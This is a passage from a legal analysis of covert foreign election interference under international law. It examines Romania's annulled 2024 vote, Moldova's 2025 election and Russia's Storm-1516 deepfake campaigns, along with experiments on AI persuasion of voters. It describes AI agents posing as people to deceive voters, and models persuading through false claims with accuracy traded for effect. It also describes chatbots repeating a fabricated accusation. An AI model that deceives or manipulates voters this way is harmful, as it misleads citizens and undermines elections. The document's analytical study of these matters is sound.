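The other part of the rule concerns government functions. The EU says that a state may violate sovereignty by interfering with another state's "inherently governmental functions" or taking them over. Slovenia says much the same, but refers to an intention to cause harm. GPIL's *Germany Calls Out Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Attacks*, on a University of Bonn site about German practice, counts the conduct of elections among these functions. The German government's own section on sovereignty does not use the phrase "inherently governmental functions", but says that foreign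 interference in the conduct of elections may breach sovereignty "under certain circumstances" and, if the interfering state uses coercion, the ban on intervention. Germany therefore accepts that non-coercive interference in an election can be unlawful, but does not specify the circumstances.

Conducting an election normally means registering voters, opening polling stations and counting ballots. False voting dates and blockades interfere with that work because officials have to correct the dates and clear the entrances. Opinions spread covertly change what voters think but don't stop officials from doing their work. On this reading, the sovereignty rule would help State B mainly with the two messages that already come closest to intervention, because it would not have to prove coercion.

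State B could argue for a wider reading based on political independence, which the German paper also places under sovereignty. That reading would be hard to limit, as with proposals to drop coercion from the rule on intervention. Supporters of a sovereignty rule use damage and loss of function to separate serious intrusions from trivial ones, but none of the positions discussed here offers a similar threshold for effects on opinions.

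The choice between the two views also determines how State B may respond. If the British view is right and the personas coerce nobody, State A has broken no rule on intervention or sovereignty, and State B may respond only with retorsion. If sovereignty is a separate rule and the campaign breaches it, State B may also take countermeasures. It might disable the servers that F uses to spread false voting dates. State A could reply that it had committed no breach and that State B was now acting unlawfully. Unless both states had accepted a court's jurisdiction, nobody would have the authority to decide which was right.

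## Romania 2024 and Moldova 2025: whether a campaign's effect on the vote matters

Governments disagree about which methods are unlawful and also about whether a campaign must have an effect. Germany's 2021 paper treats a non-violent election operation as comparable to coercion only if it actually disturbs the political system, while the African Union's position also covers attempts that fail. The difference matters for elections in two neighbouring countries. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court cancelled a presidential election after the intelligence services described a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. In September 2025 Moldova's governing party kept its majority despite what the authorities described as a large Russian effort to defeat it.

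### What the Romanian files described

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. Polls a few weeks earlier had put him in single figures, and he had declared zero campaign spending. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports that the intelligence services and the interior ministry had given the country's defence council. The fullest English account is *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024), from the national news agency Agerpres.

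The domestic intelligence service, the SRI, described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Organisers used a Telegram channel to tell users what to post and which emoji to add so that TikTok's algorithms would spread the posts. Some accounts displayed the SRI's logo, giving the impression that the security services backed Georgescu. The SRI also named a donor, Bogdan Peșchir, who, under the name "bogpr", had given more than one million euros to TikTok users. TikTok confirmed that he had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to accounts promoting Georgescu.

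The interior ministry described a separate effort involving more than 100 influencers, who were paid about 400 lei for every 20,000 followers. Most did not know they were promoting a particular candidate. They posted under general hashtags about the ideal president, while accounts that seemed to exist only for this purpose named a candidate in the comments.

The evidence of Russian involvement was weaker. The ministry noticed that part of the influencers' script matched one used earlier for a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova. According to the files, a state cyber actor had also targeted election infrastructure, and Romania was a target of aggressive Russian "hybrid" actions, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, cites Politico's assessment that the documents strongly suggested Russia had tried to swing the election but did not directly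 state it.

The agency that runs the state's secure networks found no sign that anyone had compromised voting data. If the campaign changed the result, it did so by changing how people voted.

The timing complicates even that claim. The interior ministry saw a steep rise in Georgescu's TikTok reach from 13 November but found no artificial amplification on the platform until 24 November, the day of the vote. It found that views jumped to hundreds of millions after 25 November. Those views might have helped Georgescu in the run-off scheduled for 8 December, but they came too late to affect the first round.

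### Why the Court cancelled the election

On 2 December, the Constitutional Court declined to annul the first round, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a critical commentary on a constitutional law site. Four days later, with the declassified files before them, the judges reopened the matter on their own initiative. They unanimously annulled the whole electoral process, according to the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Press Release, 6 December 2024* (2024).

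*Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the judges' reasons. They found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage through the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence. His promoters had left off the labels that Romanian law requires on election material, so voters could not recognise it as advertising, and this violated their right to correct information. The judges also found that his declaration of zero spending contradicted the files. Dobrescu uses the phrase "vote rigging" but describes the manipulation of voters.

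Little of the evidence concerned AI. Agerpres' long account of the files describes paid influencers, coordinated users and a recommendation algorithm, but does not mention AI-written content.

None of these grounds required the Court to decide who was behind the campaign. On 27 November 2026 Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in May 2025, said that Russian influence was not the reason the Court annulled the vote. Cotidianul's *Nicușor Dan aduce clarificări privind interferența Rusiei în alegerile din 2024* (2026) reproduces the post in which he clarified his remarks. He wrote that the Court's reasoning does not refer to Russian influence and that it did not matter to the annulment whether the operator was a state. He added that Russia had nonetheless tried to manipulate the election.

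People often misdescribe the ruling. In a footnote to *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*, a careful article on this area of law, Lipovský (2024) writes that the Court annulled the round "on the basis of foreign interference". A government that cited the ruling as a finding against Russia would also be misdescribing it.

### Who paid, and for whom

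Later investigations have identified some of the people who paid. Police arrested Peșchir in March 2025, and VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reports that prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery totalling $879,000. He is a private Romanian citizen, and a bribery charge does not require prosecutors to show that a foreign government backed him.

In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the influencer campaign's funding to the National Liberal Party, which was running its own candidate. The party acknowledged hiring the agency behind it but denied intending to help Georgescu. If the report is right, a mainstream domestic party paid for one of the most suspicious parts of the operation, regardless of who then used the hashtags to benefit Georgescu.

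The best evidence against Russia came nine months after the annulment. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia, some of them based there, which had targeted Romanians during the campaign (Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025)). He also described a surge of AI-made messages meant to create tension. According to SpotMedia, a Romanian news site, he said that more than 20,000 bots, created in 2022 and 2023 with email addresses registered in Russia, had promoted Georgescu on TikTok and were activated one day before the vote. The SRI had described a network that was active for two weeks, which may be a different network or the same one described differently.

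Dan called this solid proof and accepted that the authorities had previously lacked proof of Russian interference through advertising (Dumitrescu, *Romania has solid proof of Russian involvement in presidential campaign, president says*). He also estimated that Georgescu had benefited from 20 million euros of undeclared money. On 3 December 2026 Dan was still promising a full report, which he said would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). The opposition party AUR has published its own report of more than 400 pages attacking the annulment (Rachieru, 2026, *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). Prosecutors opened a criminal case into the annulment in July 2026 after receiving 600 complaints (Năstase, 2026, *Prosecutor General's Office opens "in rem" criminal case into annulment*).

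For legal attribution, the four companies matter most. Some of them were established in Russia, and the bots used Russian email addresses, which helps to show where the activity came from. Under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, the companies' conduct is attributable to Russia if a Russian state body instructed them or directed or controlled what they did, and nothing published so far establishes that. Proof of Georgescu's contacts with Moscow would show that Russia had a motive to help him, but not that it ordered the posts.

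### Why the annulment does not establish a Russian breach

The Constitutional Court applied Romanian electoral law to a Romanian candidate. Unlabelled advertising and undeclared spending break that law whether the money comes from Moscow or Bucharest. Coercion, which Romania would have to prove in a claim for unlawful intervention, was not an issue in the case.

Russia was not a party to the Romanian case and had no chance to answer the evidence, which consisted largely of intelligence summaries. Romania could still use the ruling in a dispute with Russia, because it records what the Romanian authorities knew and how seriously they took it, but an international court would have to make its own findings on attribution and breach.

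The annulment could support a different argument, one that does not depend on whether the posts persuaded anyone. Romania had to void more than nine million votes and spend another five months choosing a president. Under the control model of coercion, in which one state deprives another of control over a decision, this looks like a severe effect, and a majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted that an act's coercive effect can be indirect.

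The weakness in this argument is that Romania's own judges cancelled the vote, four days after reviewing the same election and letting it stand. If a state's reaction could turn lawful influence into unlawful intervention, a nervous government could create a breach by cancelling its vote, and the foreign state's responsibility would depend on a choice made after its campaign had ended. The argument would be more convincing if the foreign state had intended to provoke a cancellation. Nobody has produced evidence of that in Romania's case, and a state that wanted Georgescu to win would presumably not have wanted the vote cancelled.

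### Moldova's election of September 2025

Moldova, which has about 2.4 million people, elected a parliament on 28 September 2025. The pro-European party of President Maia Sandu faced several pro-Russian rivals. Much of the alleged covert activity led back to Ilan Shor, a Moldovan businessman convicted of a huge bank fraud, who lives in Moscow and has organised pro-Russian politics there.

In a BBC investigation published a week before the vote, an undercover reporter joined a network over Telegram and was offered about 3,000 lei ($170) a month to post against the governing party on TikTok and Facebook. Trainers told recruits to write the posts with ChatGPT. The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts in the network, some posing as news outlets, with more than 23 million views since January. It linked the network to Shor and found that participants were paid through Promsvyazbank, a Russian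 state-owned bank. People also used AI to write for more established pro-Russian outlets. DiResta mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the local service of a Russian state broadcaster, who used Claude to produce articles.

The authorities also alleged vote-buying. Moldovan police said in 2024 that Shor's network had paid some 130,000 people around that autumn's presidential election and referendum on joining the EU. Before the 2025 vote, Sandu accused the Kremlin of spending hundreds of millions of euros to buy hundreds of thousands of votes. She made that claim as incumbent president during the campaign, and the 2024 payments are better documented.

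Six days before the election, police carried out about 250 raids and detained 74 people over what they said was a Russian-backed plot to cause mass riots. Most of the suspects had travelled to Serbia and, according to the authorities, received training there. EDMO (2025), a European network that monitors disinformation, passed on a warning from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The institute believed the Kremlin was preparing potentially violent protests to remove Sandu after the vote, whatever the result.

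Sandu's party won just over half the vote and 55 of the 101 seats.

### One campaign or several

A court that judged each of the activities in Moldova separately would reach very different conclusions about them. The paid posts are covert persuasion, which most governments do not call intervention. A plan to start riots and force a president from office comes close to the support for violent overthrow that the 1970 Declaration condemns, and to Germany's example of disinformation that provokes election violence.

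Vote-buying falls somewhere between them. Someone who takes the money can still vote freely in a secret ballot. But a bribe gives the voter a reason unrelated to who should govern, which democracies try to keep out of elections. A foreign state that bought enough votes would come closer to deciding the outcome itself than one that argued for the same candidate. The payments would also be easier to count than the voters persuaded by argument.

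It makes most sense to assess the parts together when one organisation planned them for one purpose. The alleged riot plan would then help to show the purpose of the posts. If an account's operators spend the summer telling Moldovans that the election will be stolen, while also recruiting people to riot when the result comes in, the posts prepare the public for the riot. A court could reasonably count them as part of a coercive plan.

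A post does not become coercive because the same paymaster also bribed voters, unless the post helped the bribery. A claimant also cannot attribute a poorly proved part of a campaign to a state by pointing to a well-proved part. Because the International Court of Justice requires state control over each operation, Moldova would have to show that Russian state bodies directed the riot training as well as the posting, or that both followed from one Russian instruction. Shor's role suggests a common organiser, but Moldova would still have to show that he acted for the Russian state. Payment through a state-owned bank does not prove this, since a bank can process a payment without ordering the work.

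Romania is a weaker case for treating the parts as one. The known actors include a domestic donor, an agency hired by a mainstream party and four companies with Russian links, and nobody has publicly shown that they worked together. Georgescu and the alleged paramilitary leader Horațiu Potra went on trial in September 2026 over a plan to turn protests in Bucharest violent. Prosecutors say the two men discussed the plan immediately after the election was annulled (Mediafax, *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins*, 2026). On that account, the plan was a response to the annulment and is hard to see as part of the campaign before the vote.

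### How far AI can move a voter in an experiment

If the effect of persuasion matters legally, it helps to know how large that effect can be. Two large studies published in December 2025 addressed this question.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments run during three election campaigns. Each participant was randomly assigned to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and support was measured on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. In the United States, with 2,306 participants about two months before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was roughly four times the effect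 of video advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), the models moved opposition voters by about ten points.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 if they had started out disagreeing. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

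In both studies, the models persuaded mainly by offering many facts and claims, some of them false. Participants in the election experiments were persuaded even though they knew they were talking to an AI model. This is a problem for Schmitt's theory, which treats hiding the speaker's identity as the wrong, because a campaign's effect on voters may depend little on the deception that is supposed to make it coercive. The experiments cannot show whether a model posing as a neighbour would persuade more or less, and a court would need that comparison.

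### Why real campaigns reach so few

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and talked with the model for several minutes, unlike voters who scroll past a stranger's post. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words, and many political posts are much shorter.

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues took this difference into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. The researchers then added the cost of getting a voter to pay attention and estimated that a chatbot would cost between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, against about $100 for conventional methods,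 but that conventional campaigns were much easier to expand to more voters.

The best study of a real covert campaign gives little support to anyone trying to prove an effect. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to what appeared in their Twitter feeds in 2016, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Internet Research Agency's accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and those who saw most of the posts were strong Republicans, whom the agency had little need to convince. Anthropic similarly found that most of the AI content it traced in 2026 attracted little or no genuine engagement.

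A large audience does not prove influence either. The Moldovan network's 23 million views amount to about ten per inhabitant, though some of the viewers were surely abroad or bots. The party that the network attacked won the election. It might have won by more without the campaign, but the view count is not evidence of that.

A large effect is more plausible in Romania than in Moldova because Georgescu rose so fast, but the repeat election is evidence against one. The authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and George Simion, the AUR leader, won about 41 per cent in the first round in May 2025. He and Georgescu together had won about 37 per cent in the annulled round. Anger at the annulment probably accounts for some of Simion's votes, but a large part of the electorate still wanted a far-right candidate six months after the TikTok campaign. The campaign may have had more effect on which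 far-right candidate these voters chose than on whether they chose one.

### Whether an attempt is enough

Lipovský makes a good case that coercion need not succeed. If it had to, he argues, the rule would protect a state that gave in but not one that resisted. The accounts of coercion discussed earlier differ on this, and the table compares them for three possible results. It assumes that each account would otherwise accept covert persuasion as a possible method of coercion, which many lawyers deny.

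| Approach | The campaign reaches almost nobody | It changes minds but not the result | It changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitt | Enough, if the state intended to coerce | Enough | Enough |
| African Union | Enough, if the attempt was coercive | Enough | Enough |
| Lipovský | Depends on the expected effects | Probably enough | Enough |
| Germany | Not enough | Only if trust or turnout suffers badly | Unclear |
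| Wheatley | Not enough | Doubtful | Enough |

Germany's entry in the last column reflects its paper's requirement of a "substantive disturbance" of the political system. A few thousand people changing their minds in a close election may not visibly disturb that system. As Lipovský notes, Germany accepts that persuading large groups not to vote could be comparable to coercion, but does not say whether persuading them to vote differently would be.

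Much of the disagreement depends on whether coercion is defined by the methods a state uses or by their effects. Lipovský attributes the first view to Ohlin, who holds that deception is not a coercive method, however well it works. On that view, the persuasion experiments are legally irrelevant. Lipovský himself would look at scale and reach. Because he does not require a campaign to succeed, he has to rely on the effects a state could expect when it launched the campaign. He accepts that states have not yet endorsed this reading.

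His approach fits both cases on which lawyers agree. A failed attempt to alter the vote count is unlawful because altering the count would take the decision away from the state. An open broadcast is lawful even if it sways an election. Covert persuasion is harder because it is still unsettled whether it would be coercive even if it worked. Counting failed attempts doesn't settle this, because if changing voters' minds by deception is not coercion, trying and failing to change them isn't either.

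Requiring a campaign to have changed the outcome would create serious practical problems. In Romania's annulled round, Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so a modest effect could not have put him in the run-off. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. A campaign that took that many votes from the third-placed candidate, the prime minister, would have decided who faced Georgescu, and no investigator could detect so small an effect among more than nine million votes. The requirement would also make the same campaign lawful or unlawful depending on how close the race was.

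Effects matter more clearly once a breach is established. Under the ILC Articles, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused, and countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury suffered. A state that proved an unlawful but ineffective campaign could demand an end to it and seek an acknowledgement or apology. The state would struggle to claim the cost of a repeat election unless it could show that the campaign, and not its own decision, had made one necessary.

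### Proving an effect in State B

Suppose the party that State A wants to weaken loses to its nearest rival by 3,000 votes. State B obtains F's logs, showing that the agents held long conversations with 20,000 of the party's supporters. Lin and colleagues' results in Canada and Poland suggest that about 2,000 of them might have changed their voting intention. If about 40 per cent of that effect lasted until polling day, as in the British study, about 800 supporters would have voted differently. If they all switched to the rival, each would change the margin by two votes, so the campaign would account for about 1,600 of the 3,000.

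The agents would have needed about 37,500 such conversations to account for the whole margin, or fewer than two a day for each of 400 accounts over two months. F's agents could easily write that much. The difficulty would be finding tens of thousands of the party's supporters willing to argue with a stranger for several minutes, which real campaigns have usually failed to do.

State A would dispute every step of this estimate. The figures come from other countries, from volunteers and from conversations in which people knew they were talking to an AI model. The party may have lost because of a scandal or a bad economy. Since the ballot is secret, State B cannot check how the 20,000 people voted. It could compare them with similar voters whom the agents did not contact if it had surveyed both groups before the campaign. But a government rarely has such a survey for a campaign it does not know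 about. The platforms hold the records of who saw what, and Lipovský expects any measurement to depend heavily on access to them.

State B would do better to prove what State A expected. Instructions that named a marginal constituency, a target number of conversations or a plan to depress turnout would show what effect State A wanted, and F's weekly reports would show whether State A believed the plan was working. This evidence would support a claim under any approach that accepts attempts, but it would not satisfy Germany or Wheatley, who look for an actual result. State B would also still have to persuade a court that winning voters over by deception can be coercion.

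## Storm-1516: AI-made election disinformation attributed to Russian military intelligence

Romanian prosecutors traced part of the 2024 campaign there to companies with Russian links, but nobody has published evidence that a Russian state body instructed those companies. By contrast, the United States and Germany have connected work like Storm-1516's to Russia's military intelligence service (GRU). Storm-1516 is the researchers' name for a Russian operation that invents scandals about foreign politicians and spreads them through staged videos, imitation news sites and influencers with large followings.

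### The think tank and the GRU officer

On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist writer Aleksandr Dugin, and its director, Valery Korovin. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, a GRU officer affiliated with the Center had directed Korovin and his staff since at least 2024 to carry out influence operations against that year's presidential election. The staff worked directly with a GRU unit responsible for sabotage, political interference and cyberwarfare against the West.

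The staff used generative AI to produce false stories quickly and published them on websites that imitated real news outlets. The sites appeared to confirm one another's stories, so a reader looking for a second source could find one. The Center ran its AI tools on its own server because foreign hosting companies would have blocked the work. GRU money helped pay for the server, the rent of the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. Some of the money went to facilitators in the United States, which raises a separate question about that country's duties.

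The private server also limits the evidence. Anthropic could describe the campaigns in its 2026 report because the operators had used its models. When a group runs its own model, no AI company has records of the group's instructions, so an investigator has to rely on payments, witnesses or the server itself.

The Treasury's announcement mentions a manipulated video containing baseless accusations against a 2024 vice-presidential candidate, but does not name Storm-1516. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes fraudulent Storm-1516 videos that made unfounded accusations against the Democratic candidate, Tim Walz. A German spokesman later said that a GRU-supported think tank in Moscow had taken part in Storm-1516, presumably meaning the Center, though it may be only one of several groups behind the operation.

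### Germany's accusation

On 12 December 2025 Germany's foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador over the federal election held that February. *Germany Blames Russia for Cyberattack on Air Safety, Election Interference* (Khera, 2025) quotes a ministry spokesman as saying that Germany could "state definitively" that Russia had tried to influence and destabilise the election through Storm-1516. A think tank and other groups had spread deepfakes and other AI-generated material. Much of the campaign was invented claims about Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor, and the Green politicians Robert Habeck and Annalena Baerbock. Other stories claimed that the far-right AfD was missing from ballot papers in Leipzig and that someone in Hamburg had destroyed AfD votes before the count.

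The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd" and denied that Russian state bodies were involved. The German spokesman said Germany had "absolutely solid proof" but could not describe it without revealing how its intelligence services worked.

At the same briefing he said that the GRU "bears responsibility" for a cyberattack on German air traffic control in August 2024. He attributed the election campaign to Russia, and described the think tank as supported by the GRU. Other reports link the GRU more directly to the campaign. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025), the spokesman says investigators believe that the GRU itself tried to influence the election, and in Insurance Journal's *Germany Summons Russian Envoy Over Surge in Cyberattacks* (2025), he claims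 clear evidence of its involvement in both incidents. The difference matters because support alone does not satisfy Article 8.

### The 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a recently created account on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. One was presented as a former student's confession to camera. According to NPR, 15 bot accounts shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, one of the videos was posted by three accounts with large followings, one of which had previously advertised for paid partnerships. That video had about 857,000 views within a day. X suspended the original account and one of the three large ones.

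The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation in tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the tests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Brandt says this happened because nobody had yet published a reliable account for the systems to find.

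About a week later, reports emerged of a fake newscast attacking Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The newscast used the name and photograph of a former intern, who said in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up".

Researchers have connected these videos to Storm-1516. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared the operation's earlier material. He also regards using AI to replace a real actor's face as typical of Storm-1516. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) notes that researchers have linked Storm-1516 to Russian military intelligence (the GRU), but nobody has published evidence that the GRU instructed anyone to make the Talarico videos.

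The US government had said less publicly than in 2024. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said a classified report described a Russian online campaign against candidates. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a *New York Times* story that American intelligence agencies had concluded the Kremlin authorised such operations. This is evidence that Russia was active in the midterms, but it does not show who ordered a particular video. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not answer the Associated Press's questions. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), from an independent newsletter, reported finding no statement by the night before the election in which CISA, the FBI or the director of national intelligence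 named Russia. That search is weak evidence that none existed, but it is consistent with the other reporting.

| Target | Who made the connection | Connected to | Evidence they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election, 2024 | U.S. Treasury | A GRU officer's direction and GRU money | Detailed findings, but not the documents behind them |
| German election, 2025 | German foreign ministry | Russia, through Storm-1516 and a GRU-supported think tank | None, citing intelligence secrecy |
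| Talarico, 2026 | Graphika, Alethea and Clemson University | Storm-1516 | Analysis of the videos and accounts |
| Brown, 2026 | Darren Linvill | Probably Storm-1516 | Similar methods and shared accounts |

The first two rows are political attributions by governments. The Talarico and Brown videos are linked to Russia, but the finding of GRU involvement concerns the 2024 election and does not prove that the GRU was behind these 2026 videos.

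### Whether the Center's work is Russia's conduct

The GRU is a state organ, so the officer's orders and the payments are Russia's conduct under Article 4. Russia might object that the officer gave the orders in a private capacity, as an affiliate of the Center, but that would be hard to reconcile with GRU funding and the Center's direct work with a GRU unit.

The Treasury's announcement treats the Center as an affiliate of the GRU, but describes an Iranian group sanctioned on the same day as a subsidiary of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. If that Iranian group is part of the Guard, all its official work is attributable to Iran under Article 4. The Center's work is attributable to Russia only if it fits Article 8, and the stated facts do fit if a claimant can prove them. On those facts, a GRU officer directed named people to carry out operations against an identified election. That is more than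 the funding and general planning that fell short of effective control in *Nicaragua*, and it would also count as an instruction.

The GRU's direction is more important than its money because Dugin's followers had their own political reasons to attack Western politicians, just as the contras had reasons to fight the Sandinistas. If the GRU had merely paid for a server and left the Center to decide what to do with it, Article 8 would probably not apply to the stories. The finding also refers to "various influence operations" without listing them. If the relevant operation is the whole election campaign, the order covers every story written for it, but if each video is a separate operation, a claimant would need evidence about each one.

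According to the Treasury, people at the Center used AI tools to create content under a GRU officer's direction, which puts the campaign near the lowest degree of autonomy. Nothing in the findings suggests that AI agents chose the targets, so the use of AI does not complicate this part of the case.

The sanctions are weaker evidence than the findings behind them. American rules allow the Treasury to list an organisation that "acted or purported to act" for a blocked body, even indirectly, and a group can purport to act for the GRU without any instruction from it. The European rules are similarly broad. In a written answer to parliament, the Bundesregierung (2026), Germany's federal government, said EU listings can rest on planning, directing, supporting or facilitating information manipulation. It also said the evidence covers a person's closeness to the Kremlin "und damit Zurechenbarkeit"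 ("and thus attributability"), but closeness alone does not meet any of the grounds for attribution in Articles 4 to 11.

A European allegation about another network comes closer to the legal test. In November 2026 the EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind the Doppelgänger campaign. *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (Martin, 2026) reports the EU's allegation that the firm's major interference operations need approval from Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior official in the presidential administration. The power to approve operations in advance is strong evidence of control.

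### Whether a fabricated scandal can be coercion

None of Storm-1516's known stories contained a demand on a government, so they are not coercion as extortion. The argument that they are coercion as control is stronger than it was for the opinions fake Americans posted in 2016, because Storm-1516 lied about events as well as about who was speaking. A Texan who believed the Talarico video would be judging the candidate on an assault that never happened. On Schmitt's reasoning, that distorts the voter's choice more than a lie about who is speaking does.

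But domestic campaigns also spread lies about candidates, and nobody concludes that the state has lost control of its election. The Talarico video closely resembles a faked video of a candidate taking a bribe, which the British and American positions probably would not cover. Himes made much the same distinction as the State Department had in 2016. He described a "pretty robust influence environment" but saw no sign that foreign states could interfere with the voting itself or intended to.

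The false stories about ballots come closer to coercion. An AfD supporter in Leipzig who believed that the party was missing from the ballot paper might have stayed at home, as might a voter given the wrong polling date. The story about destroyed votes in Hamburg, and a similar Storm-1516 video in 2024 that purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump, attacked confidence in the count. Officials may have to spend the last days before a vote disproving such claims, so a government that accepts a sovereignty rule could argue that the lies interfered with its conduct of the election. However, a few rebuttals would be a small interference, and the AfD still finished second with its best result.

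Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, told NPR that last-minute stories are meant less to change voters' views than to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid. That would bring the campaign closer to Germany's concern about foreign operations that dissuade significant groups from voting. But Germany also requires a serious result, and nobody has measured one.

View counts can't fill that gap. One Talarico video passed 1.3 million views, but the count does not show how many viewers were Texans who could vote. Meduza also cites Bloomberg's finding that clips from Matryoshka, a separate Russian bot network, could gain 200,000 views in an hour and then stop gaining any, with almost no likes. That network circulated deepfakes of celebrities such as Robert De Niro. The Talarico figures may be more genuine, since accounts with real audiences shared the video, but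 a court would want the platform's records.

Google and Microsoft did not act on Russia's instructions, so their chatbots' answers are not Russian conduct, but they could still be an effect of it, as when a newspaper innocently reprints a planted story. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was trying to reach the chatbots or merely benefited from them. Julia Smirnova, a German disinformation researcher interviewed in Göbel (2025), *Russian manipulation*, says Russia's newer strategies include spreading false claims so widely that they enter AI training data. Evidence that the GRU wanted chatbots to repeat the story would make it easier to treat their answers as an intended effect. It would also help Schmitt's argument, since some of the people misled were trying to check the claim. Even so, those people could consult other sources, and the chatbots' answers might well change once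 reliable reports appeared.

### What the accusations left out

Neither the U.S. nor the German government publicly identified a rule of international law that Storm-1516 had broken. The U.S. Treasury relied on executive orders and an American sanctions statute, and its announcement does not mention international law. According to press reports of the German briefing, the spokesman condemned "hybrid actions", a term with no fixed legal meaning.

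Germany's omission is especially interesting because its 2021 paper nearly fits the case. Under that paper, an operation may be comparable to coercion if it aims to erode trust in state institutions and significantly does so. *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks* (Connor, 2025) quotes the spokesman as saying that Russia's goal was to divide society and "weaken confidence in democratic institutions". That matches the aim described in the paper, but he did not claim that the campaign had achieved it. The ministry may have thought that a legal accusation would fail without that result, or it may have seen no benefit in making one.

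The German government gave another indication in May 2026, when it answered questions from AfD members about EU sanctions. It repeatedly called Russia's war against Ukraine contrary to international law, but it described Russian information manipulation as hybrid activity. It adopted the EU diplomatic service's definition of such manipulation as "a mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour". The definition allows for unlawful cases, and the answer did not address Storm-1516. The definition also refers to legality in general, and a campaign that breaks no criminal law could still breach an international obligation. But a government that regarded covert election disinformation as a settled breach of international law would probably have chosen a different definition.

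In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the International Law Commission said that a failure to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, if they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. The United States and Germany reacted with accusations and sanctions, so they cannot fairly be said to have accepted that Russia had a right to do this.

Their reaction still adds little to the case for a prohibition, because a state can object to conduct for being hostile even if it is lawful. Their failure to name a rule matters more because the Obama administration also named none in 2016. If governments keep condemning these operations without calling them unlawful, it will be harder for a claimant to argue that custom already prohibits them.

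Besides wanting to keep their own intelligence services free to act, governments may have practical reasons to avoid making legal accusations. An accusation invites the accused state to ask which rule it broke and what proof there is, and governments can impose most sanctions without proving a breach.

### The proof an international court would require

Russia does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a case about Storm-1516 would need Russia's consent or a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. The Court's approach to evidence is still the best guide to how strong the accusations are.

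The party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity and applied the same standard to attribution. Covert election interference is much less grave than genocide, so a claimant might face a lower standard. But the Court has not set out how the standard varies with gravity, and in cases about the use of force it has sometimes asked for convincing evidence and sometimes for conclusive evidence.

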